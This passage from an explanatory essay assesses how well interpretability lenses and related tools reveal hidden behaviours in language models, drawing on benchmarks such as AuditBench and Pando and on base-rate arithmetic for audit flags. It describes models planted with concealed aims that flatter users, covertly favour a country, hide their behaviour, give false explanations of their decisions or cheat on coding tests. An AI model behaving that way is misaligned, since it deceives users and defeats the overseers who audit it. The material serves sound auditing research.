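where I is the information that the output carries about the decision beyond what the transcript, the model's explanation and the new input already provide. If I is 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. If I is zero, there is no gain. Real readers aren't perfect predictors, so a readout may also help them by pointing out something they overlooked in the transcript. That is useful in an audit, but it doesn't show that the lens revealed anything hidden.

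The baseline should get as many attempts as the tool. In Donnelly and colleagues' study of unspoken evaluation awareness, the best of 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle had a median AUC of 0.632. The underlying model, without the oracle's training, scored 0.362 on that same question. But when the researchers also picked the best of the 18 for the underlying model, it scored 0.580, which reduced the oracle's advantage from 0.270 to 0.052.

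### Why there is no complete answer key

All these tests depend on cases where somebody knows the right answer, but nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents at any moment. A readout with ten relevant words would look the same whether the model represented only those ten concepts or a thousand others as well. Recall on ordinary text therefore can't be calculated, because the total number of represented concepts is unknown.

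The blogger chunweima points out in *Is there even a ground-truth for LLMs’ internal representations?* that checking a lens against the true meaning of a state is circular unless there is an independent way to find that meaning. The post proposes defining a state's meaning as the token the model would produce if the remaining layers processed the state without any further information from other positions. In one test, a prompt says that Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and asks for the city where the Louvre is. The small model Phi-2 answers Lyon. A lens based on this definition ranked Paris first at a middle layer, whereas the logit lens and Patchscopes never ranked it first.

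This definition needs no fitting texts, but it doesn't solve the problem. Treating the appearance of "Paris" as a success assumes that the model had thought of Paris, which is what the lens was supposed to test. The remaining layers can also compute new things from the state. If they can turn "spider" into "8" without using information from other positions, the definition assigns the meaning "8" to a state that contains only "spider".

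Researchers therefore work with cases where they know part of the truth:

| Substitute | What researchers know | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed tasks, such as arithmetic | The steps that a natural solution needs | Whether the model takes those steps |
| Planted behaviours or objectives | What the model learned to do | When and how it represents this internally |
| Planted decision rules | Exactly which inputs determine the answer | How the model computes the rule |
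| Networks built to run a known program | Every step of the computation | Whether trained language models work similarly |
| Natural behaviours tested by editing the prompt | Which edits change the behaviour | What happens inside the model |

We know most completely what a network computes when it is built by hand, but such networks may be a poor test of a lens. Training on language tends to align a concept with the word for it. A hand-built network can work without this alignment, so a lens could fail there and still work on a real model. Tests on planted behaviours can instead overstate how well a lens works, because narrow training can make those behaviours unusually easy to see.

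*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checks for models with planted behaviours. Training should reliably install the behaviour, and the model should keep its general abilities, because a damaged model reveals little about how capable models work. The paper also records whether earlier studies checked that a model's internal states remained natural. According to the paper, the original study of a model with a hidden objective measured the behaviour but did none of the other checks.

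### What recent benchmarks found

Several 2026 benchmarks use these substitutes to test interpretability tools. Their results for lenses are mostly discouraging, but most of the benchmarks tested the logit lens and only one included the J-lens.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model, use one additional tool and make ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. The logit lens helped little on any type of model.

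This was a narrow test of the logit lens, covering only one layer and 50 general prompts. The benchmark also showed that users can miss evidence that a tool gives them. In one case, an SAE displayed features about the format of programming contests, a clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. An assessment should therefore score a tool's output separately from the conclusions that people or AI agents draw from it.

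In *Pando*, the answer key is exact. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. The table shows its accuracy with different kinds of extra information:

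| Extra information | No explanation learned | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced a particular decision. It was the only one of these methods that helped in all three settings. An analysis of the car-buying models suggests why the logit lens didn't. Its scores mostly reflected the topic of the prompt, which the agent could already read. About 47% of the variation in those scores depended on which fact was being scored (colour, for instance), and only another 2% on whether the rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

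Like relevance patching, the J-lens uses gradients, but it may not do as well. It averages them over many texts, while relevance patching measures influence on one decision. The rules in *Pando* also concern which facts matter, and the J-lens's list of words is poorly suited to showing that.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the J-lens and one other lens on small models trained to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They then compared each trained model's states with the original model's and measured how much probability the two lenses gave to words related to the quirk.

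The tools' scores varied widely between training methods, and the method that made one planted quirk easiest to read often didn't do so for another. Szablewski and colleagues estimated chance scores by applying the scoring for one quirk to models with a different one. Many logit-lens scores fell below this level. Quirks were generally harder to find in models that had learned them only by imitating another model's answers. A lens's recall on one quirk may therefore reflect how the researchers planted it. They recommend testing each tool on models from many training methods and reporting how strongly each model shows the quirk.

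Natural behaviours avoid this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in ordinary models and then test its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A second agent read the original transcript and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour.

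Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs all failed to improve these predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a lens, but one that produces separate words would probably have the same difficulty.

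### What a flag is worth

Once an auditor has measured recall and the false-alarm rate, the value of a flag still depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a concealed aim, and that a tool has 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 12 of the 20 and also 49 of the other 980:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed aim | 12 | 8 | 20 |
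| No concealed aim | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 flags (20%) are right. The flags are still useful, because 61 transcripts picked at random would contain about one concealed aim. The tool is much less useful for ruling out a concealed aim. It misses 8 in the 939 transcripts it doesn't flag, so the chance that a transcript contains one falls from 2% to 0.85% when it isn't flagged.

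Reducing false alarms would make flags more trustworthy than finding more cases would. With 90% recall and the same false-alarm rate, 27% of flags would be right, compared with 55% at 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. If only 2 of the 1,000 transcripts contained a concealed aim, about 2% of the original tool's flags would be right.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they often contain similar numbers of positive and negative cases. If half of the 1,000 transcripts contained a concealed aim, the same tool would produce 300 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 92% of its flags would be correct. An auditor can't apply that percentage to real transcripts, where concealed aims are presumably much rarer.

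The measured rates are also uncertain when there are few known cases. If a tool finds 12 of 20, a 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 36% to 81%. Even a perfect score leaves room for misses. A tool that misses a share m of all cases will find 50 independent cases in a row with probability

(1 − m)⁵⁰

which is 5% when m is 5.8%. Zero misses in 50 cases are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of nearly 6%. To bring this limit below 1%, the tool would have to find 299 cases without a miss. They would have to be independent, and fifty rewordings of one blackmail scenario come closer to a single case than to fifty. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, so it can't rule out a higher miss rate for aims that nobody thought to plant.
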